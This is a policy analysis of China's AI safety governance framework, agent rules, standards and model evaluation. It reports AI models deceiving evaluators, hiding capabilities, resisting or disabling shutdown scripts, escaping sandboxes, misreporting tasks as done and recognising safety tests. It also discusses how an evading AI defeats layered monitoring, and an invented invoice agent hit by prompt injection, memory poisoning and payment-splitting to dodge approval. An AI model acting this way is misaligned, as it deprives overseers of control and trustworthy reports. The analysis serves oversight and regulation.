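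TC260 therefore splits what many researchers treat as one problem across all three classes. A model deceiving its evaluators is an inherent risk, an agent attacking a network unprompted is an application risk, and AI escaping human control is a derivative risk. This division is practical because different people usually train models, deploy agents and study society. But it can hide how one risk leads to another. A model that concealed its abilities in a test may later get access to a company's files and programs.

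### From a future danger to reported incidents

Loss of control has moved up in the framework since 2024, and the drafters have changed how they write about it.

| Edition | Where it appears | How the drafters describe it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Last of all the risks, under "ethical risks" in the use of AI | In future, AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans |
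| 2.0 (2025) | Also in a new principle, and at the head of an appendix on trustworthy AI | A sudden leap in intelligence, larger than anyone expected, might come before AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power |
| 3.0 (2026) | Preface, fifth principle, introduction to the risk classes, an entry on model behaviour and Box 1 | AI already shows signs of improving itself; individual models have resisted shutdown and misled evaluators |

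The 2024 version lists risks that resemble science fiction, including self-awareness. In 2025 the drafters added a sudden leap as a mechanism, along with a principle on "preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and mentioned a possible "AI breaking loose". In another commentary, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the second edition had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Sheehan and Singer, who quote him, treat such commentaries as a useful guide to how influential scholars read the text, but an imperfect guide to future regulation.

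By 2026 the drafters could point to incidents, and the fifth principle now gives the uncontrolled behaviour of agents as its example of a prominent risk. This makes the danger more credible but also more ordinary. Joint guidelines on agents that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026 list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Loss of control in this sense is a malfunction that a technician can deal with. The preface describes a much larger danger, a technology whose development people no longer direct.

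Chinese writers have not settled which of these the term means. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no definition of loss of control (失控) for AI in the Chinese literature. In general Chinese usage, it explains, the word covers both a thing failing to operate according to set rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to steer and manage it. The cases in Box 1 mainly fit the first meaning, since people did eventually notice what the models had done. The second edition used the term in another sense when it warned of "loss of control" over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The worry there was that terrorists might obtain the knowledge through AI, with the AI doing exactly what they asked.

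A report presented on *All Governances Papers*, a page from the British AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of lost control: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. A refusal to shut down that an engineer overcomes within the hour would be at the mild end of such a scale, and the future that TC260's preface describes would be at the severe end.

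### Can one method deal with both?

The framework's general method is to find risks early and fix them. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), experts explaining the third edition on state television described systems that can discover, locate and deal with problems at every stage, from collecting data to withdrawing a product. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) had already described the second edition as a change from a static list of risks to governance over a system's full life cycle.

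For most of the entries, the method is sound in principle. If an attacker has poisoned training data, engineers can examine the data, remove the false material and retrain the model. This works because the poisoned data does not change in response to inspection, and because a late repair is still worth making. But Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the same broadcast that China still lacks regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails.

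A model that behaves differently under inspection removes one of these conditions. Ma Xingjun, who studies self-improving AI at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Zhang that he has seen AI systems change the measure of success and then report the task as finished. When the code is complicated and the reports are long, people cannot check everything, so they end up asking the AI, with no good way to tell whether to trust its answers. Ma says researchers mostly solve 9,999 cases in 10,000. The remaining case almost never occurs but may have severe consequences, and looking for it is expensive and may earn a company little. Still, he considers AI a tool and finds talk of doomsday exaggerated.

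The other condition, that a late repair still helps, fails if the harm is irreversible. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, the Communist Party's own training institution, makes this criticism in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025). He argues that existing studies treat AI as an ordinary social risk, whose process and outcome the authorities try to control, and neglect what an outcome may do to the future. He draws a comparison with the Chernobyl nuclear accident and recommends planning for the worst case, with safety thresholds, redundant protection and more transparent algorithms. His article doesn't commit any institution to this view, but the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, raises a related doubt in the preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). It acknowledges that AI safety is harder to test than traditional network and data security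 and that traditional management mechanisms fit it poorly.

A defender of the single method can fairly reply that inspectors can examine the companies, chips and software involved in self-improvement, and that a system on its way out of control would probably show smaller faults first, like those in Box 1. If regulators deal with each fault promptly, they might never face a loss of control. Under the framework's second principle, regulators should "run alongside" the technology (随行伴跑). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said on state television that this ensures the framework and the technology develop in step. In China Daily, Wen similarly rejects a fixed balance between safety and innovation and wants the level of protection to depend on the specific risks identified along the way.

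That answer depends on whether regulators can keep pace with AI, a question raised in the preface. The three editions give some reason to doubt it. TC260 has revised the framework once a year, which is quick for a standards body, but the industry had already reported the cases in Box 1. If AI systems begin to shorten the time between model generations, yearly revisions will describe risks that have already changed.

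Some Western frameworks handle the problem separately. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misalignment and AI that can do machine-learning research in a separate part, with their own capability levels. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an American evaluation organisation, draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which names loss of control as one of four severe risks that developers must assess. A capability threshold lets a developer act on what a model can do before it has done any harm. Deception remains a difficulty, however, because a model that hides its abilities could also stay below the threshold.

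TC260's commitment to study guidelines for catastrophic risks suggests that its drafters do not think their general method is enough for every risk. How much effort goes into those guidelines will depend on the priority officials give them, and the signs are mixed. *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a ChinaTalk interview from May 2026, includes the view that Beijing had raised the subject but had not made up its mind. In an earlier report, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but gave the risk medium to low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Ranking by likelihood makes sense for frequent flaws that engineers can correct, but it is a poor guide to a failure that might happen only once and that nobody could reverse.

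## How the framework grades and controls risk

TC260 grades uses of AI to decide how much protection each one needs. Under the second principle of its Framework 3.0, the grade depends on the setting in which people use a system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. Regulators and companies then match their measures to the grade, so more dangerous uses get stronger safeguards. They should revise both the grades and the measures as the technology changes.

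According to SESEC, TC260 had only the general idea of grading AI systems in 2024. The second edition added the three criteria and five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Framework 3.0 keeps the criteria and has an appendix on the principles of grading. China National Radio reports that the new edition puts more emphasis than earlier ones on grading risks and matching measures to the grade.

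The setting affects how much harm a mistake can do. A model that writes a clumsy birthday greeting does no damage, but the same model could harm a patient if a hospital used it to sort emergency cases. The level of intelligence matters because a system that plans and acts on its own can do a lot before anyone notices. Scale affects how many people a single fault reaches.

The criteria can conflict, and the principle itself gives them no weights. Suppose a regulator has to grade a surgical robot in one hospital and a chatbot that tells jokes to 100 million people. Averaging the criteria would lower the robot's grade because of its small scale. If the regulator instead graded each system by its highest-risk criterion, the robot would rank high, but so would the chatbot because of its large audience, and much of the industry would soon be in the upper grades.

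The criteria also suit uses of AI better than they suit models. A newly trained frontier model has no setting or users yet, so it can be graded only on its intelligence. If its developer keeps it in-house, where a few hundred engineers use it to build the next model, the scale stays tiny, even though the preface's warning about AI that improves itself concerns this kind of use. A regulator could give such a model the top grade for its intelligence alone, but only if the regulator knew the model existed.

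The first edition of the framework contained a partial remedy. TC260 wanted the authorities to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity exceeded a certain threshold, as well as systems in particular industries. Such a threshold can apply to a model before anyone uses it.

### Measures and duties

Framework 3.0 organizes its technical measures by the three classes of risk, so an engineer can find the remedy for a given flaw. Sheehan and Singer describe a similar pairing of risks and countermeasures in the standards plan that followed the first edition.

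According to China National Radio, the framework "walks on two legs", technology and management. The technical leg includes safety testing, software that recognises harmful content, and records that let investigators trace a fault to its source. For agents, the three protections in Box 2 work as successive layers:

- Limits on the model's behaviour make it less likely to attempt something harmful.
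- Isolation restricts what the model can reach if it makes the attempt anyway.
- Real-time monitoring lets an operator notice and step in.

Layers like these work best when they fail independently. If three layers each independently missed one attack in ten, only one attack in a thousand would get through. That assumption fails when an AI system is trying to evade the layers, because it can search for an action that all three miss. Box 1 includes models that altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, so the drafters know that a model can attack the safeguard itself.

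For management, Framework 3.0's third principle divides responsibility among model developers, service providers and users. Chapter 5 organizes its guidelines by stage instead, from research to use. SESEC dates this arrangement to the second edition. It suits an industry in which one company often develops a model, sells access to it and uses it internally.

Companies have most of the responsibility. According to China National Radio, they should build safety requirements into a product at every step from design to withdrawal, and have internal rules and an emergency plan. Government departments write the rules, improve the standards and monitor the results. Industry bodies collect case studies and pass on news of incidents.

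The framework gives users duties too, and the 2024 edition was strict with those in important fields such as government and public safety. TC260 told them not to rely completely on AI for decisions, to record when people overruled the system, and to be ready to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident. The last duty is demanding because an office that has left a task to AI for several years may no longer employ anyone who can do it by hand.

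Wang Zhiwei, the CAC official who complained on state television about missing tests, also saw a weakness in coordination. He said that AI creates complicated risks where it overlaps with data security and personal information protection, and that both the compliance requirements and the technical tools for these overlaps need strengthening.

### The regulatory sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator might limit how many people try a new product, then watch the results. If something goes wrong, the damage should stay small, and the regulator and the developer can learn from it. Framework 3.0's first principle recommends sandboxes to allow room for mistakes with new technology and for correcting them. Chapter 4 calls for sandboxes that are flexible, dynamic and controllable.

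Engineers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computing environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. When the product on trial is an agent, both kinds of sandbox matter. A legal limit of 500 users does little good if the agent can get out of its technical sandbox and reach other people's systems, as models in Box 1 did.

Trials of this kind suit products whose mistakes are visible and reversible. If a delivery robot keeps blocking the pavement, its maker can recall it and change the software. An agent that might escape has to be securely isolated before the trial begins, so the trial cannot be used to test the isolation. Under the same principle, the authorities are to act promptly against risks to the public, national security or human survival. This gives a regulator grounds to stop a trial but does not help it notice the danger in time.

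### The 2026 rules for agents

Framework 3.0 devotes about nine of the 48 pages in its Chinese version to Appendix 2, a risk management framework for agents, compared with three pages for the grading of all AI risks. The joint guidelines on agents of May 2026, which preceded it, require developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times.

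These abilities depend on one another. An operator must notice a payment before blocking it, and can recover only if the system recorded what the agent changed. The speed of agents makes all of this harder, since an agent may finish a task before a person has read the first alert.

Under the guidelines, users should also keep final authority over the decisions an agent makes by itself. This is the closest thing in China's agent rules to Xi's demand for human control, but it could mean several things in practice. A user might approve each action in advance, approve only the important ones, or have the right to reverse an action later. Approval in advance gives the most protection but saves the least work. A right to reverse is convenient, but it helps little once the agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger. In a company, it is also unclear whether "the user" is the employee using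 the agent or the employer who chose it and set its permissions.

A more detailed document followed in June. Xinhua's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026) announces a guide to grading the safety of AI assistants, which the news agency's website wrote with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and others. The guide is separate from TC260's framework. TC260 grades the danger of a use, while the guide's five levels, L1 to L5, grade the strength of an assistant's protection. An L1 assistant meets the industry's basic requirements, and an L5 assistant should withstand advanced and persistent attackers. A buyer is supposed to judge the risk of the task and then choose an assistant with enough protection for it.

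The guide sets safeguards for each step of an agent's work, from input to cooperation with other agents. Agents should resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, keep the memories of separate sessions apart, and have only the access they need, which security engineers call least privilege. A person must review risky operations, and in financial services that includes every operation that moves money. In medicine, an agent's advice may not replace a licensed doctor's.

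Under the guide, assistants for government offices need a check on "ideological security", which has little to do with accidents or hackers. The drafting team also recommends giving assistants a trusted knowledge base to prevent errors and align their values. The advice may be sound, but Xinhua, whose website helped write the guide, stands to gain from it because the agency offers its own news archive for this purpose.

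### An illustrative case: the office agent

The following example is invented, including its figures and its grade. A trading company with 40 employees gives an AI agent access to its email and bank account. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against the orders and pays them.

The setting involves money and private correspondence, so a mistake could be expensive but would hardly endanger anyone's life. The agent plans and acts by itself, which raises the grade, while the small scale lowers it. A grade of "considerable", the middle level on the 2025 scale, seems reasonable. If the vendor sells the same agent to 100,000 companies, each customer still sees a small use but the vendor should see a very large one, so the grade depends partly on who assigns it.

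Three of the failures that TC260 lists for agents are likely here. Most of the measures below come from the June guide.

| Failure | How it might happen | Measure | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess permissions | The agent can read every mailbox and pay anyone, and a thief steals its login | Access to invoices only; payments only to known suppliers | The thief can still misuse the access that the agent really needs |
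| Hijacked goal | Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to pay a different account | A filter for malicious instructions; a person approves payments | New wording gets past the filter, and the invoice looks normal to the person |
| Corrupted memory | A fake email leads the agent to save false bank details for a real supplier, and it uses them weeks later | Separate sessions, encrypted storage, protection against tampering | Nobody tampered with the storage: the agent saved the false details itself |

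Human approval is the main safeguard in this example, but it takes a lot of time. If the agent handles 120 invoices a day and an employee spends one minute on each, the reviews take two hours a day, and the employee soon stops reading carefully. The company might therefore require approval only for payments above 10,000 yuan. An attacker who learns of the limit can then have the agent make 30 payments of 9,900 yuan, or 297,000 yuan in all, without anyone reviewing them. A cap on the daily total would prevent this, but the company would probably add one only after the first theft.

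Other problems are beyond a single office's control. Even without an attacker, an agent might split a payment to avoid an approval step that slows its task. A fault in the underlying model could appear in all 100,000 companies on the same day, and the trading company cannot examine the model. If the employee approved a fraudulent payment that the agent had recommended, the company, the vendor and the model's developer could blame one another.

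### How guidance acquires force

No law requires the trading company to follow Framework 3.0. In China, however, a technical document can start as advice and later bind companies in practice, through a process that involves several kinds of document.

| Document | Issuer | Force | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | CAC, often with other ministries | Binding | The 2023 rules on generative AI |
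| Mandatory national standard | National standards authorities | Binding | Labels on AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard | National standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a law, regulation or contract refers to it | Basic security requirements for generative AI services |
| TC260 guidance | TC260 | Voluntary | Framework 3.0 |
| Group standard | Industry association | Voluntary | Requirements for the behaviour of agents |

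Advice often moves up this table. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that industry bodies can bring users and security firms together to write group standards, which may then become industry or national standards. The China Software Industry Association's *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), a group standard on the security of agents' behaviour, came out and took effect on 10 October 2025.

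TC260's own documents can become standards in a similar way. In February 2024 the committee published a technical document on the security of generative AI services, and by May it had a draft national standard on the subject. The final version, a recommended standard, took effect in November 2025.

A serious risk that appears in the framework may never become something a company has to test for. *AI Policy in China*, a talk from 2024, points out that the May draft did not specify long-term risks, although TC260 wrote about them at length in its first framework a few months later. In September 2025 the committee also issued guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents, but according to AI Safety in China, these do not explicitly address the risks of frontier AI.

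Guidance can also gain force without becoming a standard if regulators use it as a benchmark, as Wen expects. A company that ignores the guidance breaks no law, but it will have more to explain if its product causes harm or needs official approval. Companies that follow the guidance may also win customers' trust, Wen says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a Chinese text of his television interview.

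Geopolitechs likewise describes the framework as a toolbox rather than hard law, and presents TC260's yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy. Such a framework lets the regulator change its expectations without asking the legislature, but companies have to guess which recommendations officials will treat as requirements. A large firm with good contacts in the ministries will guess better than a small one.

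### Can standards replace a limit on pace?

China's approach is to keep improving safeguards while AI development continues, rather than hold back the most capable models until safeguards catch up, as advocates of a slowdown want. One advantage is that a standard can set different requirements for a hospital and a games company. Another is that it can be updated regularly, as TC260 has done with its framework every year.

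Wen describes this rhythm as "small steps, quick running" (小步快跑). He thinks matching protection to risk does not hold back innovation, because innovation without safety does more damage and so may not benefit society at all.

Defenders can add that comprehensive laws are slow to pass and quickly become outdated. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add provisions on general-purpose models before they passed it in 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* explains that China has preferred to put AI provisions into existing laws. But the AI provision in the revised Cybersecurity Law creates no new binding duties for developers. China may still pass a broader law. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into one, and *AI Safety in China* covered experts' drafts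 in October.

The defenders are probably right that few legislatures could have moved as fast as China's standards bodies. By Wen's account, agents that carry out tasks became important at the end of 2025. TC260's framework gave them a separate section about nine months later, and the software association's standard on agents came even earlier. AI Safety in China reports that in April 2026 TC260 put agent safety, guardrails and the grading of AI applications among its priorities for the year.

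But someone can want a slowdown without wanting a comprehensive law, so showing that standards are faster than legislation does not settle the dispute. That depends on whether standards can keep up with new models. The voluntary guidance on agents took nine months. If the generative AI standard is a fair guide, a national standard would take nearly two more years, during which several generations of models could appear.

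Standards also have to describe a failure before they can prevent it. The June guide could cover malicious instructions and stolen credentials because engineers already knew about them. They knew much less about models that hide their abilities from evaluators. Limiting the pace of development has an advantage here because it gives people more time to find and fix problems that nobody has described yet. Some experts want standards written with future risks in mind. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, told the first meeting of an expert group he chairs to anticipate frontier risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology describes defences for AI systems as still at an exploratory stage.

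The other weakness is that the strictest rules apply only once a service is offered to the public. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI exempts developers who offer no public services. A company that uses a powerful model only in its own laboratory therefore falls outside the main binding rules, though the framework's voluntary guidelines on research and development still apply. The Straits Times reports that China's standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments but do not require it. Officials can make up for some of this by pressing companies, which have good reasons to keep regulators happy, but they first have to know what is happening in the laboratory.

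Grading risks is compatible in principle with slowing development. TC260 could respond to an "extremely serious" risk by requiring the developer to stop training a more capable model until it has proved that it can control the present one. This rule would restrict only a handful of laboratories and would not affect hospitals, games companies or the office agent. It would also require tests that a model could not cheat and a regulator with access to unreleased models.

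## How the Chinese state evaluates AI models

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must normally test it, send the results to the CAC and wait for clearance before launch. This check mostly concerns whether the model's answers break China's content rules. Several Chinese institutes also study more dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but they have no known power to stop a release.

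### What an evaluation can show

Evaluators can try to find out three different things about an AI system:

- **Content compliance:** whether the model's answers obey the rules on what it may produce. Testers ask prepared questions and count the unacceptable answers.
- **Reliability:** whether the system does its job correctly in ordinary use. A hospital, for example, needs to know how often a model misreads a scan.
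- **Dangerous capability:** whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network by itself and, if it could, whether the safeguards hold. Testers give the model good tools and many attempts, and try to get the most out of it.

A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. A model that never produces anything forbidden may still be good at hacking, and a model with no dangerous abilities may recommend the wrong dose of a medicine. A company can tolerate a few biased answers in a thousand, but even one usable recipe for a pathogen may be unacceptable. Testers who find no dangerous ability may not have tried hard enough to bring it out.

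### Registration and filing

The oldest procedure is the algorithm register. The rules behind it, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover software that decides what people see online, such as news feeds, search rankings and shopping recommendations. If the software can shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company has to file it with the CAC and assess its security. The filing duty has also applied since January 2023 to software that generates text, voices, images or virtual people, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026).

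The Cyberspace Administration of China has 30 working days to register an algorithm or reject it and explain why, according to the advisory firm Asia Growth Partners. Companies that break the rules face warnings, a suspension of updates and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, according to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert. A suspension would harm a large technology company far more than a fine of that size.

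China's first rules specific to generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 17 of the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires a security assessment, as well as the algorithm filing, for any service that can shape opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any popular chatbot.

A company with its own model files with the provincial office of the CAC, and the national office then reviews the application. This takes three to six months, according to an online guide by Tech Jack Solutions. A company that builds an app on a model already on file only has to register with the province, and needs less paperwork because the original developer has done most of the testing. The process can be quick. Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot 16 days after the 2023 rules took effect, according to *China's "Mythos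 moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (Hogue-Spears, 2026).

By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 435 apps had registered locally, as the news service MLex reported in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert counted another 48 national filings in January and February in *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 72 more in March and April, bringing the total to 868. These totals include only successful applications, so they are weak evidence of how strict the reviewers are, but they do show that the check has not prevented a large market from developing.

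### Test questions and pass marks

The tests follow a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It is formally voluntary, but its question banks also appear in Tech Jack Solutions' list of what a filing must contain. Companies that have to pass the tests, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped write the standard.

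Developers do most of the work themselves. They put together at least 2,000 test questions, update them every month and try a sample of them on the model. TC260's 2024 forerunner of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, already told them to submit an assessment report with their filing. The main pass marks are as follows:

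| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

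An acceptable answer avoids all 31 risks on the standard's list. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including pornography and incitement to subvert the state, and nine are forms of discrimination. Five concern commercial wrongs, such as stealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as those in medicine or finance. Developers need at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others.

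None of the 31 entries mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Instructions for a weapon could fall under the general entries on terrorism, national security or illegal content. Even then, the tester would judge whether an answer was acceptable, and would not measure what the model could do for a determined user with good tools.

The standard includes questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs" that a general-purpose model has to answer. Without them, a developer could pass by teaching the model to refuse everything about Chinese politics. The developer instead needs a model that discusses these subjects in an acceptable way.

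A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still meet the 90% mark. Since the questions are meant to provoke bad answers, ordinary users should see far fewer. The mark is sensible for rude or biased text, but it would be poor protection against someone who wants help with a pathogen. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, seven attempts would give that person a better than even chance of getting help.

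### After release

Testing continues after launch. Under the standard, providers should watch for malicious inputs, regularly check the model for backdoors, and repeat their own safety assessment after important updates. When providers discover illegal output, the 2023 rules require them to stop it, retrain the model, and report it to the authorities.

A provider that breaks the 2023 rules faces penalties under existing laws. If those laws don't cover the violation, officials can warn the provider or order it to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the first phase of one campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information.

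Those numbers show that the CAC can act against services on a large scale, but it is less clear how thoroughly it can check what happens inside a company. In a note to their English translation of the standard, staff at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because companies compete fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

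### The MIIT-linked benchmark

In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, an institute under MIIT, began work on a safety benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing models. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre invited companies and experts to help build it. The centre argued that existing frameworks do not meet complex governance needs and that industry needs a standard testing platform.

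The benchmark is to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Testers will combine human checks with stress tests and fuzzing, in which software feeds a model many unusual inputs. They will look for invented facts, data leaks and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

According to the centre's notice, the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard, which the centre helped to draft, has the same number of risks and categories, so the two lists are probably the same. If they are, the benchmark will give companies a common way to measure content and some kinds of reliability, but it will not directly measure the ability to carry out cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or escape control. The jailbreak tests would still be useful, because the same tricks can defeat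 safeguards against dangerous requests. As of early December 2026, the centre does not appear to have announced its partners or any results.

### Who evaluates, and who can stop a release

China has no single counterpart to the British government's AI Security Institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared at the Paris AI summit in early 2025, comes closest in name, but it is a network of organisations. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe a system in which laboratories, universities and standards bodies each do part of the work.

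| Body | Work on evaluation | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Reviews filings for public AI services | Can refuse a filing or have a service suspended |
| MIIT's research centre | Is building the new benchmark | None known |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Tests models and issues certificates | None known |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Builds models and testing tools | None known |
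| CnAISDA | Links research bodies and represents them abroad | None known |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Develops tests for extreme risks | None known |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is perhaps the most technically capable of these institutions. Its platform OpenCompass runs hundreds of tests on Chinese and foreign models, and its director, Zhou Bowen, wants to test models and agents throughout their lifetimes. Paul Triolo, who attended the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society, found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to other companies' unreleased models or that its findings affect official approval.

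The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging competitors. Independent evaluators are hard to find because the best ones tend to have built such systems themselves. They know how to work with intermediate versions of a model and read its internal signals, neither of which an outsider can see by using the finished chatbot. *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of forecasts by staff at the newsletter ChinaTalk, raises a similar worry about advice to the government, since everyone with the expertise to brief officials also has a stake in the industry.

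The CAC's formal power covers only public services because, as Hogue-Spears points out, the 2023 rules regulate the service and not the model. Informal pressure extends further and can stop a release without any written rule. One of ChinaTalk's forecasters thinks developers keep in regular contact with regulators and would probably seek informal approval before releasing a very powerful model. Guests on a ChinaTalk podcast episode discussed why a laboratory that gave no warning would be engaging in "very bold and self-destructive behavior".

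### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Chinese evaluators have paid some attention to loss of control. CAICT, a think tank under MIIT, included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" among the topics of the safety benchmark it launched in April 2024, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter. An update a year later covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to invent facts.

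Ding first concluded that the benchmark had shrunk, but corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) after finding that CAICT had also tested the safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two of them high-risk. For the 2026 round, companies could register for tests in areas such as AI coding, agents and smartphones, and CAICT planned to publish results and issue certificates. Concordia AI notes that CAICT's November 2025 report also counts "alignment resistance" and self-awareness among "frontier risks".

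The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the researcher Zeng Yi, goes further with its ForesightSafety Bench, which covers autonomous agents and catastrophic and even existential risks, according to Graylin and colleagues. Other bodies focus more on ordinary security. The Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute helped create the DSPSafeBench benchmark in 2024. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* describes a new centre for security testing, risk assessment and standards.

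This work does not yet determine which models reach the public. One ChinaTalk contributor writes that the government does not seem to check releases for cyber or biological capabilities, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 without visible scrutiny. Officials could have examined it privately. Still, people close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin, another of the Asia Society's observers in Shanghai, that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse.

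China's compulsory tests mainly measure whether models comply with content rules and, to a lesser extent, whether they are reliable. Work on dangerous capabilities is mostly research or voluntary testing.

### Company pledges and unpublished results

Chinese regulators rely heavily on developers of the most advanced models to behave responsibly. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that the rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The system depends on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", in words quoted by ChinAI. CAICT has a central role in companies' voluntary safety commitments, according to Concordia AI.

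Outsiders have trouble checking whether companies keep such promises. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

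Companies may have tested many of these models privately, and those behind a public chatbot should have gone through the CAC's assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a comparison of AI companies by an American non-profit, found major gaps in disclosure and safety frameworks at the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and also at the American companies xAI and Meta. The institute added that some of these companies had taken promising steps.

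Private testing can satisfy a regulator who sees the results, but it does not help a foreign hospital that wants to use a Chinese model or a researcher who suspects the test was too easy. CAICT publishes findings but keeps most of the models anonymous, so a buyer can learn that a dangerous model exists but not which one.

### Could the same system test for more than content?

Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, so they have little reason to test for dangers that the regulator does not ask about. Several people he spoke to also blamed American chip restrictions, because a laboratory short of computing power has less to spare for testing.

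Defenders answer that the system is broader than its critics suggest and that officials can extend it. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts consider the country's multi-agency governance of AI already fairly comprehensive. Hogue-Spears argues that the CAC could add capability tests to the existing filing without a new legal theory. Developers would have to disclose advanced cyber and autonomous abilities, and report more carefully when they retrain a model or connect it to new tools.

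He is probably right about the law. The testing itself is harder, because a list of 2,000 questions will not show whether an agent can break into a power company. Evaluators would need realistic networks to attack, specialists in biology and hacking, and enough time and computing power to bring out a model's best performance. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks, and that the science of measurement was immature everywhere. Triolo saw considerable progress by July 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

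### Models that recognise a test

Box 1 of Framework 3.0 includes models that recognised they were being evaluated and behaved differently. In June 2026 the research lab Neo Research found that Chinese models had also learned to recognise safety tests, going from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*). DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it was given was probably fictional. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 could also tell when it was being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

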